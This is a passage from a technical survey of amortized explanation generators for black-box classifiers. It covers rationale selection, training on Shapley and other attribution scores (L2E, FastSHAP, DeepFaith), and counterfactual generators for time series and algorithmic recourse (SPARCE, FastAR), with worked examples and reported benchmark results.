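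Relaxations have lower variance than policy gradients. According to Jang and colleagues, the variance of a policy gradient grows with the number of choices, which is a problem for long texts. In their test, a network with binary random units predicted the lower half of a handwritten digit from the upper half. The plain policy gradient reached a loss of 72.0 and the relaxation 58.5. MuProp, a policy gradient with a more elaborate baseline, reached 58.9, which suggests that most of the gap was due to noise that a good baseline can remove. However, MuProp's baseline uses the gradient of the loss, which a strict black box does not provide.

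*Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables* (Bastings, Aziz and Titov, 2019) provides the closest comparison for a recurrent generator. Bastings and colleagues rebuilt Lei and colleagues' generator with the same kind of recurrent units and got a precision of 94.8% for appearance, 95.1% for smell and 80.5% for palate. They then replaced the generator's binary random choices with samples from a distribution they call HardKuma. It stretches a smooth random variable from the range 0 to 1 to a slightly wider one, such as −0.1 to 1.1, then sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. Many samples are therefore exactly 0 or 1, and the rest lie in between. A differentiable formula produces the samples from uniform noise, so training doesn't need a policy gradient.

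With the same share of words selected, precision rose to 98.1%, 96.8% and 89.8%. The gradient may not account for all of the improvement, because Bastings and colleagues also computed the length penalty exactly instead of from samples and adjusted its weight automatically to hit a target length. They also trained the predictor jointly with the generator, so the result does not show what would happen with a frozen $f$.

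Later work has improved both approaches. *Gradient Estimation with Stochastic Softmax Tricks* (2020) used convolutional networks on the beer reviews and relaxed a selection that models correlations between words. It selected contiguous phrases, while less structured methods selected scattered words, and it had the lowest error and the highest precision. *SIMPLE* (2022), a newer gradient estimator for choosing exactly $k$ words, almost always had a lower error than L2X's relaxation on the smell ratings. Both papers predict human ratings, without a frozen $f$.

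In *Leveraging Recursive Gumbel-Max Trick for Approximate Inference in Combinatorial Spaces*, Struminsky, Gadetsky and colleagues (2021) use policy gradients and draw the $k$ words one at a time without replacement, so each draw depends on the earlier ones even without a recurrent state. The method performed competitively with relaxations. They also note that relaxations are hard to use when the model must not see some of its inputs, as with a rationale, because soft weights let a little of every word through.

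For a frozen $f$, access often decides the matter:

| Training method | What it needs from $f$ | Bias | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient on $f$ | An output for every sampled selection | None | High without a good baseline |
| Relaxation through $f$ | Gradients, and outputs for partly weighted words | Some, less at low temperature | Low, but higher at low temperature |
| Relaxation through an approximator | One output per full text | Some, plus the approximator's errors | Low, but higher at low temperature |

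A model behind a public interface accepts only text, so it can't take an input in which the word "not" has a weight of 0.72. This rules out the method in the second row. The choice between the other two depends partly on how many queries they need. With 100,000 training texts and five sampled selections for each, the policy gradient needs 500,000 queries per pass through the data, on top of the 100,000 for the full texts. An approximator needs only the 100,000 queries for the full texts, and later passes can reuse the results.

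Tucker and colleagues combine the two by using the relaxation only to build a baseline for the policy gradient, which removes much of the noise and leaves the estimate unbiased. They note that a learned, differentiable function can replace the true cost in that baseline. For a black-box $f$, an approximator could be that function. Its errors would make training noisier but would not change which selections score best, because the scores would still come from $f$.

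## Training a generator to predict importance scores

A rationale marks each word as kept or dropped, while an attribution gives each word a number, such as −0.5 for "not" and +0.1 for "good". Numbers are easier to train on because the generator's scores change smoothly with its parameters, so ordinary backpropagation works without a policy gradient or a relaxation. The main difficulty is finding target scores, since exact Shapley values for a long text take far too many queries to the black-box model, and some other kinds of score have no agreed correct value.

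A developer can train the generator in three ways. The first is to run a slow explanation method, the teacher, to completion on many inputs and fit the generator to its scores. The second is to stop the teacher early and fit the generator to its rough estimates. The third is to train the generator directly on the mathematical objective that defines the scores, without a teacher.

### Copying a teacher's finished scores

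Situ, Zukerman and colleagues (2021) trained generators on precomputed scores in *Learning to Explain*, which is unrelated to the two papers of the same title in earlier sections. Their method, L2E, runs the teacher on every training text and stores the text, the class that $f$ predicts and the teacher's scores. A four-layer transformer encoder then learns to predict the scores from the text and the class. It receives the class as an extra token at both ends of the text.

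Six explanation methods served as teachers, each for a separate generator. Occlusion removes words one at a time, while LIME and KernelSHAP sample many versions of the text with words removed. The other three, plain gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and Deep SHAP, work backwards through the layers of $f$. A generator trained on one of these three doesn't need access to the inside of $f$ at run time, which is useful when the developer has that access but the system that delivers the explanations does not.

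L2E does not fit the raw scores, because they can vary a lot from run to run. One version learns only their order. The generator outputs a number $v_i$ for each word, and the loss compares every pair of words:

$$L = -\sum_{i<j} \log \frac{e^{v_k}}{e^{v_i} + e^{v_j}}$$

Here $k$ is whichever of $i$ and $j$ has the teacher score with the larger absolute value. A review of 145 words has 10,440 pairs, so for long texts Situ and colleagues recommend a version that needs less computation. It assigns each score one of five labels, from "high negative" through "neutral" to "high positive". The threshold between high and low is the average of the text's scores with the same sign. If the teacher gives the words of "This is a great movie" 0.01, −0.01, 0.02, 0.9 and 0.06, the positive scores average 0.25. "Great" is then "high positive" and "movie" is "low positive", and both labels would stay the same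 if another run of the teacher gave "great" 0.7.

The black-box models were transformers for three tasks: sorting news by topic, judging the sentiment of film reviews and deciding whether a sentence is grammatical. To measure stability, Situ and colleagues took the three most similar texts for each test text and measured how much the important words overlapped. With LIME as the teacher and five labels, the overlap on news rose from 8.6% for LIME to 13.9% for L2E. L2E's overlap was higher than its teacher's in 33 of 36 comparisons. But randomly chosen words had an overlap of 11.0% on the same news test, higher than LIME's. A generator can also raise its overlap by repeating common words whether or not $f$ uses them, so stability is of little use unless the explanations are also faithful to $f$.

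To test fidelity, the researchers gave $f$ only the most important 30% of the words and checked whether its predicted class stayed the same. On news, the class stayed the same for 100% of texts with LIME's words and 96% with those of the L2E generator trained on LIME. On film reviews, KernelSHAP's words preserved the class for 34% of texts, compared with 37% for random words, but the generator trained on KernelSHAP's scores reached 70%. The grammar task was uninformative, since neither the teachers nor L2E did significantly better than random when the researchers masked important words, perhaps because the sentences are so short.

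L2E took 0.15 seconds to explain 100 long film reviews. Plain gradients took 0.7 seconds, LIME 90, KernelSHAP 649 and Deep SHAP 1,135. L2E is faster than even a single backward pass through $f$ because its network is smaller than $f$. These times exclude the time needed to compute the training labels, which is 6.5 seconds per review if KernelSHAP is the teacher.

### Why random errors average out and systematic ones do not

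A generator can do better than KernelSHAP, the teacher it learns to imitate. Situ and colleagues suggest this is because KernelSHAP's 1,000 samples were too few for any one review, whereas the generator could learn from the samples for all the training reviews.

Suppose a word's true score is 0.4, and three runs of the teacher give 0.1, 0.7 and 0.4. A generator that has to give a single answer $a$, and trains on squared error, minimises

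$$(a - 0.1)^2 + (a - 0.7)^2 + (a - 0.4)^2$$

The loss is lowest at 0.4, the average of the labels. It is still 0.06 per label there, but all of that comes from noise in the labels.

In practice each training text usually has only one noisy label, so the averaging happens across texts. Three reviews may use "dull" in much the same way but have labels of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.4 for it. A generator that treats the three reviews alike predicts 0.4 for each. A generator that memorises the labels reproduces their noise, so a developer should stop training when the loss on held-out texts stops falling. With L2E's five labels, the generator learns the majority label instead of the average. For example, if scores were split into "low" and "high" at 0.5, two of the three reviews would have the label "low", and the generator would correctly predict "low".

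Now suppose the teacher adds 0.2 to every score. The labels become 0.3, 0.9 and 0.6, and the generator learns to predict 0.6. More data only brings its prediction closer to 0.6. Testing on held-out labels from the same teacher doesn't reveal the mistake, because those labels contain the same error and the loss is still 0.06.

The choice of teacher strongly affected the L2E results. On news, masking the words that LIME found important lowered $f$'s log-odds for its predicted class by 11.1, and masking those found by the generator trained on LIME lowered them by 11.3. With LRP as the teacher, the drops were only 1.9 and 2.1 for the same network and texts. The generator trained on gradients outperformed its teacher, with a drop of 6.6 compared with 2.7. Gradients involve no random sampling, so the generator may also smooth out errors that are fixed for each text but follow no pattern it can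 learn.

### Cheap labels instead of finished ones

If random errors average out, finished scores may be a waste of computation. Covert and colleagues develop this idea under the name stochastic amortization. Let $a(x)$ be the true scores for an input and $\tilde a(x)$ a noisy estimate. The training loss splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g_\theta(x) - \tilde a(x)\rVert^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert g_\theta(x) - \mathbb{E}[\tilde a(x) \mid x]\rVert^2 + N$$

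$N$ is the variance of the labels, which the generator cannot change. If the estimates are unbiased, their average $\mathbb{E}[\tilde a(x) \mid x]$ is $a(x)$, so training on noisy labels has the same minimum as training on exact ones. If the estimates are biased, a generator that minimises the loss perfectly still has an error equal to the squared bias, which is $0.2^2 = 0.04$ for the teacher that always adds 0.2.

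Noise in the labels can still slow training. For a linear generator trained by gradient descent, Covert and colleagues prove a bound on the remaining error that grows with the variance of the labels and is inversely proportional to the number of steps. They expect neural networks to behave similarly.

Adding the words in a single random order gives an unbiased label for their Shapley values. With the review "not good", adding "not" first gives −0.2 for each word, and adding "good" first gives −0.8 for "not" and +0.4 for "good". A generator trained on both labels equally often learns to predict their averages, −0.5 for "not" and +0.1 for "good", which are the exact Shapley values.

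Biased labels can train a worse generator than noisy ones, even when their error is lower. Suppose the true score is 0.4. Labels that are always 0.6 have a squared error of 0.04, while the labels 0.1, 0.7 and 0.4 have an average squared error of 0.06. Yet the noisy labels lead the generator to the right score because they average 0.4, and the constant ones lead it to 0.6. Covert and colleagues saw the same effect in an experiment with three estimators. SGD-Shapley, which solves the Shapley regression by gradient steps and is biased, often produced the labels with the lowest error, but generators trained on them did poorly. KernelSHAP worked well, although it also has some bias, which shrinks as the number of samples grows.

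In their main test, $f$ was a vision transformer that classifies photographs, each divided into 196 patches. The generator was a second vision transformer that started from the weights of $f$, so this was not a strict black-box setting. Each training image had one noisy label. Even when KernelSHAP used only 512 samples per label, the generator's scores were much more accurate than the labels. The generator's error was similar to KernelSHAP's with 10,000 to 40,000 samples, around ten times as many as the labels used.

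Covert and colleagues also compared the two approaches using equal amounts of computation. KernelSHAP used 2,440 samples per image on its own and 2,257 when combined with a generator, with the saved computation used for training. The generator had the lower error on every dataset, from 250 images to 10,000, so training one can be worthwhile even for a fixed set of images. LIME scores were harder to learn because their scale differs from input to input, but the generator was again more accurate than the labels it was trained on.

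### Training on the definition of the scores

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, train a generator without any labels. They start from the least-squares problem behind KernelSHAP. For an input $x$ with $d$ features and a class $y$, the Shapley values are the solution of

$$\min_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{S \sim p(S)}\Big[\Big(f_y(x_S) - f_y(x_\varnothing) - \sum_{i \in S}\phi_i\Big)^2\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i=1}^{d} \phi_i = f_y(x) - f_y(x_\varnothing)$$

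KernelSHAP's weights serve as the probabilities $p(S)$ for drawing subsets, excluding the empty and full inputs. The constraint, called completeness, is that the scores add up to the change in $f$'s output from the empty input to the full one.

KernelSHAP solves this problem again for every input. FastSHAP replaces the unknown $\phi$ with the generator's output and averages over training inputs and classes:

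$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y}\,\mathbb{E}_{S}\Big[\Big(f_y(x_S) - f_y(x_\varnothing) - \sum_{i \in S} g_\theta(x, y)_i\Big)^2\Big]$$

Each training step draws an input, a class and a subset, computes the model's output for that subset and adjusts the generator to predict that output better. A flexible enough network can minimise the loss for each input separately, and the scores that do so are the exact Shapley values, as long as they satisfy completeness.

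To enforce completeness, FastSHAP calculates how far the scores are from the required sum and spreads the difference equally over the features:

$$g_i \leftarrow g_i + \frac{1}{d}\Big(f_y(x) - f_y(x_\varnothing) - \sum_{j} g_j\Big)$$

For "not good", the only subsets to draw are "not" and "good", each with probability 1/2. Without the constraint, the loss reaches zero when the scores are −0.2 and +0.4, the changes in output from adding each word to the empty text. These scores add up to +0.2, but the required sum is −0.4. Adding half of the −0.6 difference to each score gives −0.5 and +0.1, which are the Shapley values. The equal split is also exact for longer texts, because $p(S)$ treats all features alike.

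A real generator does not reach the minimum, but the correction never increases its total squared error. If it outputs −0.3 and +0.1, the correction changes the scores to −0.4 and 0, and the squared error falls from 0.04 to 0.02. The correction can still make an individual score worse, as it does here for "good", whose score was right before. When Jethani and colleagues tested the correction on census data, the average distance from the true Shapley values was 0.050 without it, 0.041 when they applied it only after training, and 0.023 when they also applied it during training. Adding a penalty for incomplete scores made the results slightly worse.

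Gradients from a single random subset are noisy, so for tabular data FastSHAP draws 32 to 64 subsets per input and pairs each with its complement. Most models cannot take an input with missing features, so by default FastSHAP uses a surrogate network to compute the outputs for subsets. Like L2X's approximator, the surrogate predicts $f$'s output on the full input from the remaining features. This allows $f$ to be a strict black box, but the scores then describe the surrogate rather than $f$.

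On three datasets (news articles, census records and company bankruptcies), KernelSHAP needed 1,200 to 2,000 model evaluations per input to match FastSHAP's accuracy, and the best sampling method needed 200 to 500. On a set of photographs with ten classes, FastSHAP took 146 minutes to train and then explained 1,000 images in about 2.4 seconds. KernelSHAP took 18 hours for the same images, so FastSHAP took less time overall, including training, when there were more than roughly 135 images to explain. On a larger set of small images, this threshold was about 1,500 images.

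KernelSHAP is a slow baseline, though. Grad-CAM, which builds a heat map from gradients, explained 1,000 of the photographs in 18 seconds and needs no training. When Jethani and colleagues removed the most important regions first, the area under the accuracy curve was 0.51 for FastSHAP and 0.52 for Grad-CAM, where lower is better. When they kept the most important regions, the area was 0.79 for FastSHAP and 0.74 for Grad-CAM, where higher is better. They measured accuracy with another network that approximates $f$ on incomplete images, so these scores are only indirect evidence about $f$.

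Covert and colleagues found that noisy labels and FastSHAP give similar accuracy for the same amount of computation, so the choice between them is a practical one. A developer can compute noisy labels once, on many machines, and reuse them to train other generators. FastSHAP queries the model or its surrogate at every training step, but it trains on new subsets on each pass through the data. Both methods require scores that are defined either as an average that can be sampled or as the minimum of an objective. Training on finished scores works for teachers such as LRP, whose scores are defined in neither way, and it also makes sense when the scores have already been computed.

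### Shapley values for text

*Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification* (Yang, Yin and colleagues, 2023) trained a generator for two BERT models, one that classifies Yelp reviews and one that predicts whether one sentence follows from another (the MNLI task).

Yang and colleagues first measured how much KernelSHAP's output varies by chance between runs. On Yelp, two runs with 200 samples ranked the words of a review with an average correlation of 0.16 and shared about one of their top five words. The correlation rose to 0.37 with 2,000 samples and 0.63 with 8,000. Results were less stable for longer texts. Averaging over 25 random word orders was the most stable method, with a correlation of 0.84, so they trained the generator to predict its scores. The generator is a BERT network with a linear layer that turns each token's vector into a score, and it is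 trained to minimize squared error.

| Method | Rank correlation with the teacher, Yelp | Rank correlation with the teacher, MNLI | Seconds per Yelp review |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, 200 samples | 0.24 | 0.35 | 3.47 |
| KernelSHAP, 2,000 samples | 0.51 | 0.60 | 33.40 |
| KernelSHAP, 8,000 samples | 0.70 | 0.74 | 123.29 |
| Trained generator | 0.61 | 0.42 | under 0.05 |
| Teacher, run again | 0.84 | 0.75 | 183.72 |

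FastSHAP reached only 0.18 on Yelp and 0.23 on MNLI, but this was a weak version because memory limits restricted it to 32 subsets per text.

To test fidelity, Yang and colleagues masked the highest-scoring 1% to 20% of tokens and recorded how far $f$'s accuracy fell. The generator was more faithful than KernelSHAP with 200 samples and less faithful than KernelSHAP with 2,000 or 8,000. On Yelp, however, the table shows that the generator is closer to the teacher than KernelSHAP with 2,000 samples. Close agreement with a teacher, even a good one, therefore does not establish fidelity.

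A low squared error can also hide large differences in ranking. Two KernelSHAP runs on Yelp with only 25 samples had an average squared difference that rounds to zero, but their rankings had a correlation of 0.04. This can happen when all the scores are close to zero, because tiny differences are then enough to change their order. A developer who trains on squared error should therefore check rank correlation too.

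A trained generator always gives the same scores for the same text, but randomness in training affects those scores. Scores from generators trained on the same data with different random seeds had a correlation of 0.76 on Yelp and 0.77 on MNLI. When the generators were trained on different random tenths of the data, the correlation fell to 0.40 on Yelp and 0.45 on MNLI. Users who see the same explanation every time may not realise that another training run would have ranked the words differently.

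The labels took far more computation than the explanations. About 5,000 labelled reviews were enough for good results on Yelp, but at 184 seconds each, computing the labels would take more than ten days on a single graphics processor. Covert and colleagues' argument suggests labelling more texts with fewer word orders each, which Yang and colleagues did not try. They found that a few word orders are useful at run time. Adding two word orders to the generator's scores raised the correlation on Yelp from 0.61 to 0.64, while two orders alone reached 0.52. With five orders, the generator's scores made almost no difference, as the correlation was 0.71 with them and 0.69 without.

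Yang's doctoral dissertation, *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), presents the study again with the same figures and the same order of fidelity. It adds no independent replication.

### Filtering several teachers

Averaging cannot remove a teacher's systematic errors, so *DeepFaith* (Guo, Ding et al., 2025) tries to remove bad explanations before training. It runs up to 14 teachers on each input and drops near-duplicate explanations, which would otherwise give one type too much weight. It then scores the rest on ten fidelity metrics, most of which measure how $f$'s output changes when features are removed. An explanation becomes a training label only if it passes a threshold on all ten metrics.

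DeepFaith's generator, a transformer encoder, first learns to match the surviving explanations. Training then shifts gradually to a second loss, which rewards a correlation between the total score of a set of features and the change in $f$'s output when that set is missing. On one set of medical images, the area under the curve for deleting important regions, where lower is better, was 0.36 with both losses, 0.46 with the first alone and 0.83 with the second alone, where training failed to converge.

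In all 12 combinations of dataset and model, DeepFaith had or tied for the best average rank on the ten metrics. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same metrics were used to select the labels and evaluate the result, and the second loss closely resembles several of them. LIME and KernelSHAP also had only 10 samples per explanation, both when supplying labels and when serving as baselines. Yang and colleagues found KernelSHAP's rankings on Yelp almost random even with 25 samples.

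Guo and colleagues also argue that one ideal explanation would be best on all ten metrics. Their proof assumes that removing features with a larger total score always changes $f$'s output at least as much. In "not good", removing "not" changes the output by 0.8, but removing both words changes it by only 0.4. DeepFaith's scores lie between 0 and 1, so the two words can never have a smaller total than "not" alone, and the assumption fails.

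Filtering can also introduce bias. If a filter rejects the label 0.1 and keeps 0.7 and 0.4, the generator learns 0.55, the average of the two remaining labels, instead of 0.4, the average of all three. A developer with unbiased noisy labels should keep all of them, and filter only when the teacher's errors do not average out.

### Scores from a recurrent generator

None of these generators is recurrent. L2E and DeepFaith use transformer encoders, Yang and colleagues use BERT, and Covert and colleagues' image generator is a vision transformer. FastSHAP uses small fully connected networks for tables and a convolutional network for images. DeepFaith explains two LSTM text classifiers, but in those cases the LSTM is the black-box model $f$.

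A recurrent version needs only a small change to Lei and colleagues' selector. At each word, the selector computes a logit $a_t$ from its forward and backward hidden states and turns it into a probability. An attribution generator can output $a_t$ as the word's score, since scores can be negative. The losses stay the same, whether the generator is trained on a teacher's scores, on noisy estimates or with the FastSHAP objective. L2E supplies the predicted class as a token at each end of the input, which also suits a bidirectional network because both passes then begin with the class. The completeness correction can be applied only after the network has scored every word.

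The argument about noisy labels also applies to RNNs because it depends on the squared loss, not the architecture. The accuracy figures may not hold for them, because the BERT and vision transformer generators started from pretrained weights, which Covert and colleagues found made training faster and more stable. An RNN trained from scratch may need more labels, although L2E also started from random weights and worked.

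A generator that reads only forwards and scores each word as soon as it reads it also can't use the words that follow. In "not good", the right score for "not" is −0.5. Suppose it is +0.3 in "not bad" and the two reviews are equally common. When the network reaches "not", its input so far is the same in both reviews, so it minimizes squared error by giving −0.1 in both. More training or better labels won't help. The generator can wait a few words before scoring each one, which delays the explanation, or it can revise its earlier scores at every step, which makes the work per step grow with the length of the text.

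## Generating counterfactual sequences

A counterfactual generator changes an input so that $f$ classifies it differently. Running $f$ once on the changed input shows whether the classification changed, a check that is not possible with an attribution. Keeping the change small and realistic is harder. Most recurrent generators of this kind work on time series, such as heartbeats or recordings of movement.

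### Four competing goals

*Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Should be Human-Centered and Temporally Coherent* (Chukwu, Schouten et al., 2025) lists the usual goals for a counterfactual. $f$ should give it the desired class (validity), and it should stay close to the original input (proximity), change few values (sparsity), and look like real data (plausibility). Plausibility is harder to achieve for time series than for tables because a change at one moment may require matching changes at others (Schlegel and Seidl, 2026, *What-If Explanations Over Time*).

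Suppose $f$ raises an alarm when four hourly readings add up to more than 8. The readings 2, 3, 4, 3 add up to 12, so the alarm goes off. A typical normal series is 1, 1, 1, 1. Three changed series would all stop the alarm:

| Changed series | Sum | Total change ($L_1$) | Euclidean distance ($L_2$) | Largest single change ($L_\infty$) | Values changed ($L_0$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 2 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
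| 2, 3, 0, 3 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 8 | 4.2 | 3 | 4 |

Lowering every reading by 1 and making a single drop to 0 produce the same total change. The first has the smaller Euclidean distance. The second is sparser, but would look odd in a quantity that changes slowly. The typical normal series is the most realistic of the three, but its total change is twice as large as necessary.

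The developer has to weight these goals against each other. For each input, Wachter and colleagues' search can increase the weight on validity until the prediction is close enough to the target. A generator is trained with the same weighting for all inputs and produces each counterfactual in one pass, so some of its counterfactuals fail to flip the prediction.

### An LSTM generator for heartbeats

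Van Looveren, Klaise and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional Generative Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, built a recurrent generator for electrocardiograms (ECGs). At each time step, an LSTM receives the current reading, 64 random numbers, and learned vectors (embeddings) for the class $y$ that $f$ predicted and the target class $y'$. It outputs the amount $\delta_n$ to add to the reading. One generator can serve every target class because the target is an input.

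Let $G(x, y, y')$ be the complete changed series $x' = x + \delta$, leaving out the random numbers for brevity. The generator's loss is

$$L = \text{CE}\big(f(x'), y'\big) + 2\,\lVert x - x' \rVert_1 + L_G + 2\,\lVert x - G(x', f(x'), y) \rVert_1$$

The cross-entropy term CE rewards validity, and the next term rewards proximity. $L_G$ rewards plausibility and comes from a discriminator, a second LSTM that learns to tell real series from generated ones:

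$$L_G = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log\big(1 - D_n(x'_n, y')\big)\Big]$$

$D_n$ is the discriminator's probability, at step $n$, that the series is real. A step with $D_n = 0.1$ adds −0.11 to the loss and a step with $D_n = 0.9$ adds −2.30, so the generator lowers its loss by making each step look real. Scoring every step also shows which part of the series looks unrealistic. The discriminator also receives the class, so a counterfactual for "normal" has to look like a normal heartbeat, not just any heartbeat.

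The last term of the loss enforces cycle consistency. If the generator receives its own counterfactual, with the original class as the target, it should return the original series. This discourages the generator from replacing every abnormal heartbeat with the same normal one, because it could not then recover the originals.

Training requires $f$'s predictions but no true labels. It also passes gradients through $f$, so $f$ is not a black box in the strict sense. After training, the generator requires only the predicted class from $f$. Van Looveren and colleagues describe $f$ as bidirectional but do not say the same of the generator. If the generator processes the beat only forwards, the predicted class is its only direct information about later readings, and that class is available only once $f$ has processed the whole beat.

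The data were 5,000 heartbeats from one patient with severe heart failure, each with 140 readings. Van Looveren and colleagues merged the four abnormal classes into one, trained the generator on 4,500 heartbeats and tested it on the other 500. $f$ was an LSTM with 99% accuracy. They compared the generator with CFProto, a per-instance search that uses typical examples of each class as guides. To measure plausibility, they used the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD²), which is a distance between two sets of samples. Lower is better throughout:

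| Measure | CFProto | LSTM generator |
|---|---|---|
| $L_1$ change | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| MMD², all heartbeats | 0.027 | 0.035 |
| MMD², heartbeats that $f$ calls normal | 0.22 | 0.096 |
| MMD², heartbeats that $f$ calls abnormal | 0.21 | 0.15 |

CFProto makes smaller changes than the generator and does better when all heartbeats are pooled, but the generator does better within each class. A slightly altered abnormal heartbeat scores well in the pooled comparison because it still resembles real abnormal heartbeats, even though $f$ now classifies it as normal. The results do not include flip rates or running times. They cover only one patient, so they cannot show whether the generator would work for another.

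More realistic counterfactuals don't always require larger changes. On census records, Van Looveren and colleagues' fully connected generator scored better than CFProto on MMD², a measure of realism, and changed both numbers and categories less. DiCE, which is a search method like CFProto, changed fewer categories than either.

### Changing fewer values with SPARCE

Lang, Ilg and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Sparse Counterfactual Explanations For Multivariate Time Series*, object that Van Looveren and colleagues' sample counterfactuals change every time step. Their own method, SPARCE, uses a two-layer bidirectional LSTM that also outputs changes, but its last layer makes it easy to output a change of exactly zero. For each value in the series, that layer computes two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and subtracts one from the other after replacing negative numbers with zero:

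$$\delta = \max(a, 0) - \max(b, 0)$$

If $a = 0.7$ and $b = -0.2$, the change is +0.7. If $a = -0.3$ and $b = 0.4$, it is −0.4. If both are negative, it is zero. An ordinary output layer produces an exact zero only if its single output happens to be 0, so it nearly always changes every value a little.

The loss has five terms. Three of them reward validity, realism and a small $L_1$ change, much as before. The fourth penalises the number of changed values, and the fifth, the jerk term, penalises differences between the changes at neighbouring time steps:

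$$L_{\text{jerk}} = \sum_{t} \lVert \delta^{t+1} - \delta^{t} \rVert_2$$

The last two terms can conflict. In the alarm example, lowering every reading by 1 has a jerk of 0 but changes four values. The single drop to 0 changes one value but has a jerk of 8 (4 on the way down and 4 on the way back).

Lang and colleagues compared SPARCE with an iterative search and two other adversarial generators on three datasets. *Catching* records the arm movements of healthy people and patients with autism or a movement disorder as they catch a ball. *MotionSense* holds phone sensor readings from people who are walking, jogging or using stairs. *Moving Box* is artificial, and its designers know which values determine the class. All three generators use the same kind of bidirectional LSTM. The one labelled "GAN" (generative adversarial network) outputs a complete new series, while CounteRGAN and SPARCE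 output changes. Prediction error is the distance between $f$'s output and the target class, and lower is better in every row:

| Dataset | Measure | Search | GAN | CounteRGAN | SPARCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catching | Prediction error | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| | Average $L_1$ change | 1.66 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| | Values changed | 100% | 100% | 100% | 27% |
| MotionSense | Prediction error | 0.37 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
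| | Average $L_1$ change | 1.32 | 0.71 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| | Values changed | 100% | 100% | 100% | 22% |
| Moving Box | Prediction error | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| | Average $L_1$ change | 1.32 | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.40 |
| | Values changed | 100% | 100% | 100% | 30% |

Outputting changes instead of a whole series reduces the average change by about a third to a half. SPARCE reduces it further and leaves roughly three quarters of the values unchanged. Most of this sparsity comes from the output layer. Without the count and jerk penalties, SPARCE still changed only 32% of the values on Catching, 22% on MotionSense and 26% on Moving Box. The count of changed values has zero gradient almost everywhere, which may explain why penalising it adds so little. SPARCE did less well with some other target classes. When the target on MotionSense was walking instead of climbing stairs, the prediction error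 rose from 0.04 to 0.19 and the share of changed values from 22% to 42%.

The search is a weak baseline. It starts from random values instead of the original series and runs for 100 steps, so it inevitably changes the whole series. On Moving Box, it almost never reached the target class. Comparing the three generators with each other is more informative because they share an architecture.

On Moving Box, SPARCE's changes also overlapped most with the values that determine the class. On Catching, its counterfactuals kept the distances between body parts closest to those in the real recordings. Lang and colleagues limited the generator's output to the features that describe the catcher, so it could not alter the ball's position.

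Including training, SPARCE took 398 seconds to explain the Catching test set, while the search took 693. On MotionSense, SPARCE took 1,669 seconds and the search took 2,678. On Moving Box, SPARCE took 21,138 seconds, nearly six hours, and the search took 1,755, but the search produced hardly any valid counterfactuals.

### Sequences of actions

A counterfactual can be realistic but useless as advice. In one of Van Looveren and colleagues' census examples, the counterfactual for an unmarried 20-year-old with a high school education is a married 54-year-old with a degree. Such a person may well exist, but the 20-year-old can't use the example to decide what to do next.

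*Amortized Generation of Sequential Algorithmic Recourses for Black-box Models* (Verma, Hines and Dickerson, 2021) presents FastAR, a generator trained to output a series of steps. For example, a 25-year-old cleaner who was refused a bank loan might first take a degree, finish it at 28 or 29, and then find a better-paid job. The explanation is a sequence, although the input is an ordinary table row.

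FastAR treats the task as a Markov decision process, in which an agent repeatedly observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward. The state is the person's current set of features. An action changes one feature that the person can control. A transition rule then works out the new state, including side effects, so a higher level of education can also raise the person's age. The rule blocks impossible actions, such as becoming younger. For an action $a$ that leads to the state $x'$, the reward is

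$$r = -\text{cost}(a) - \lambda\, d(x', \mathcal{D}) + \begin{cases} 100 & \text{if } f \text{ gives } x' \text{ the desired class} \\ f_{y'}(x') & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $d(x', \mathcal{D})$ is the distance to the nearest training example and $f_{y'}(x')$ is the probability that $f$ gives to the desired class. That probability guides the agent before it has flipped any predictions. Each later reward counts for 1% less than the one before, which favours short paths.

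The bonus for flipping the prediction, 100, has to be large. With two classes, an agent that stays just short of the flip earns almost 0.5 per step. Under the 1% discount, doing this forever is worth up to $0.5 / 0.01 = 50$, so if the bonus were only 1, the agent could do better by never flipping.

Verma and colleagues trained the policy, the network that chooses the actions, with a policy gradient method, which requires only $f$'s outputs. The policy is a small fully connected network, not a recurrent one. It needs no memory because the current state contains everything that affects the next step. A recurrent policy would make sense if, for example, the penalty for an action depended on what the person had already done.

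They tested FastAR on three datasets about credit and income, with a small neural network as $f$. DiCE-Random tries random changes for each person separately. The greedy search takes the action with the highest immediate reward.

| Dataset | Method | Predictions flipped | Features changed | Seconds per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | FastAR | 97.3% | 1.22 | 0.07 |
| | DiCE-Random | 100% | 1.93 | 0.17 |
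| | Greedy search | 49.8% | 1.81 | 4.59 |
| Adult Income | FastAR | 100% | 1.00 | 0.015 |
| | DiCE-Random | 100% | 1.64 | 0.22 |
| | Greedy search | 97.7% | 1.18 | 0.27 |
| Credit Default | FastAR | 99.9% | 1.01 | 0.051 |
| | DiCE-Random | 100% | 2.33 | 0.39 |
| | Greedy search | 65.1% | 1.25 | 4.67 |

FastAR changed the fewest features, and its changes to numerical features were much smaller than DiCE-Random's. It was modestly faster than DiCE-Random, but training took one to two hours per dataset. On German Credit, FastAR saved 0.1 seconds per person, so it would have to generate 72,000 explanations to make up for two hours of training, and the test covered only 257 people. Other search methods were far slower. For example, a gradient-based version of DiCE took 479 seconds per person on Credit Default.

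FastAR's changes always followed the rules about which features can change, but Verma and colleagues built those rules into its transitions and gave the competing methods only some of them or none. The results also provide little evidence about longer plans, because FastAR usually ended up changing a single feature, possibly over several steps, and so rarely had to combine changes to different features.

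Making counterfactuals realistic can conflict with flipping the prediction. When Verma and colleagues raised the weight $\lambda$ on realism from 0.1 to 10, the share of flipped predictions fell from 97.3% to 40.5% on German Credit and from almost 100% to 47.3% on Credit Default, but stayed at 100% on Adult Income.

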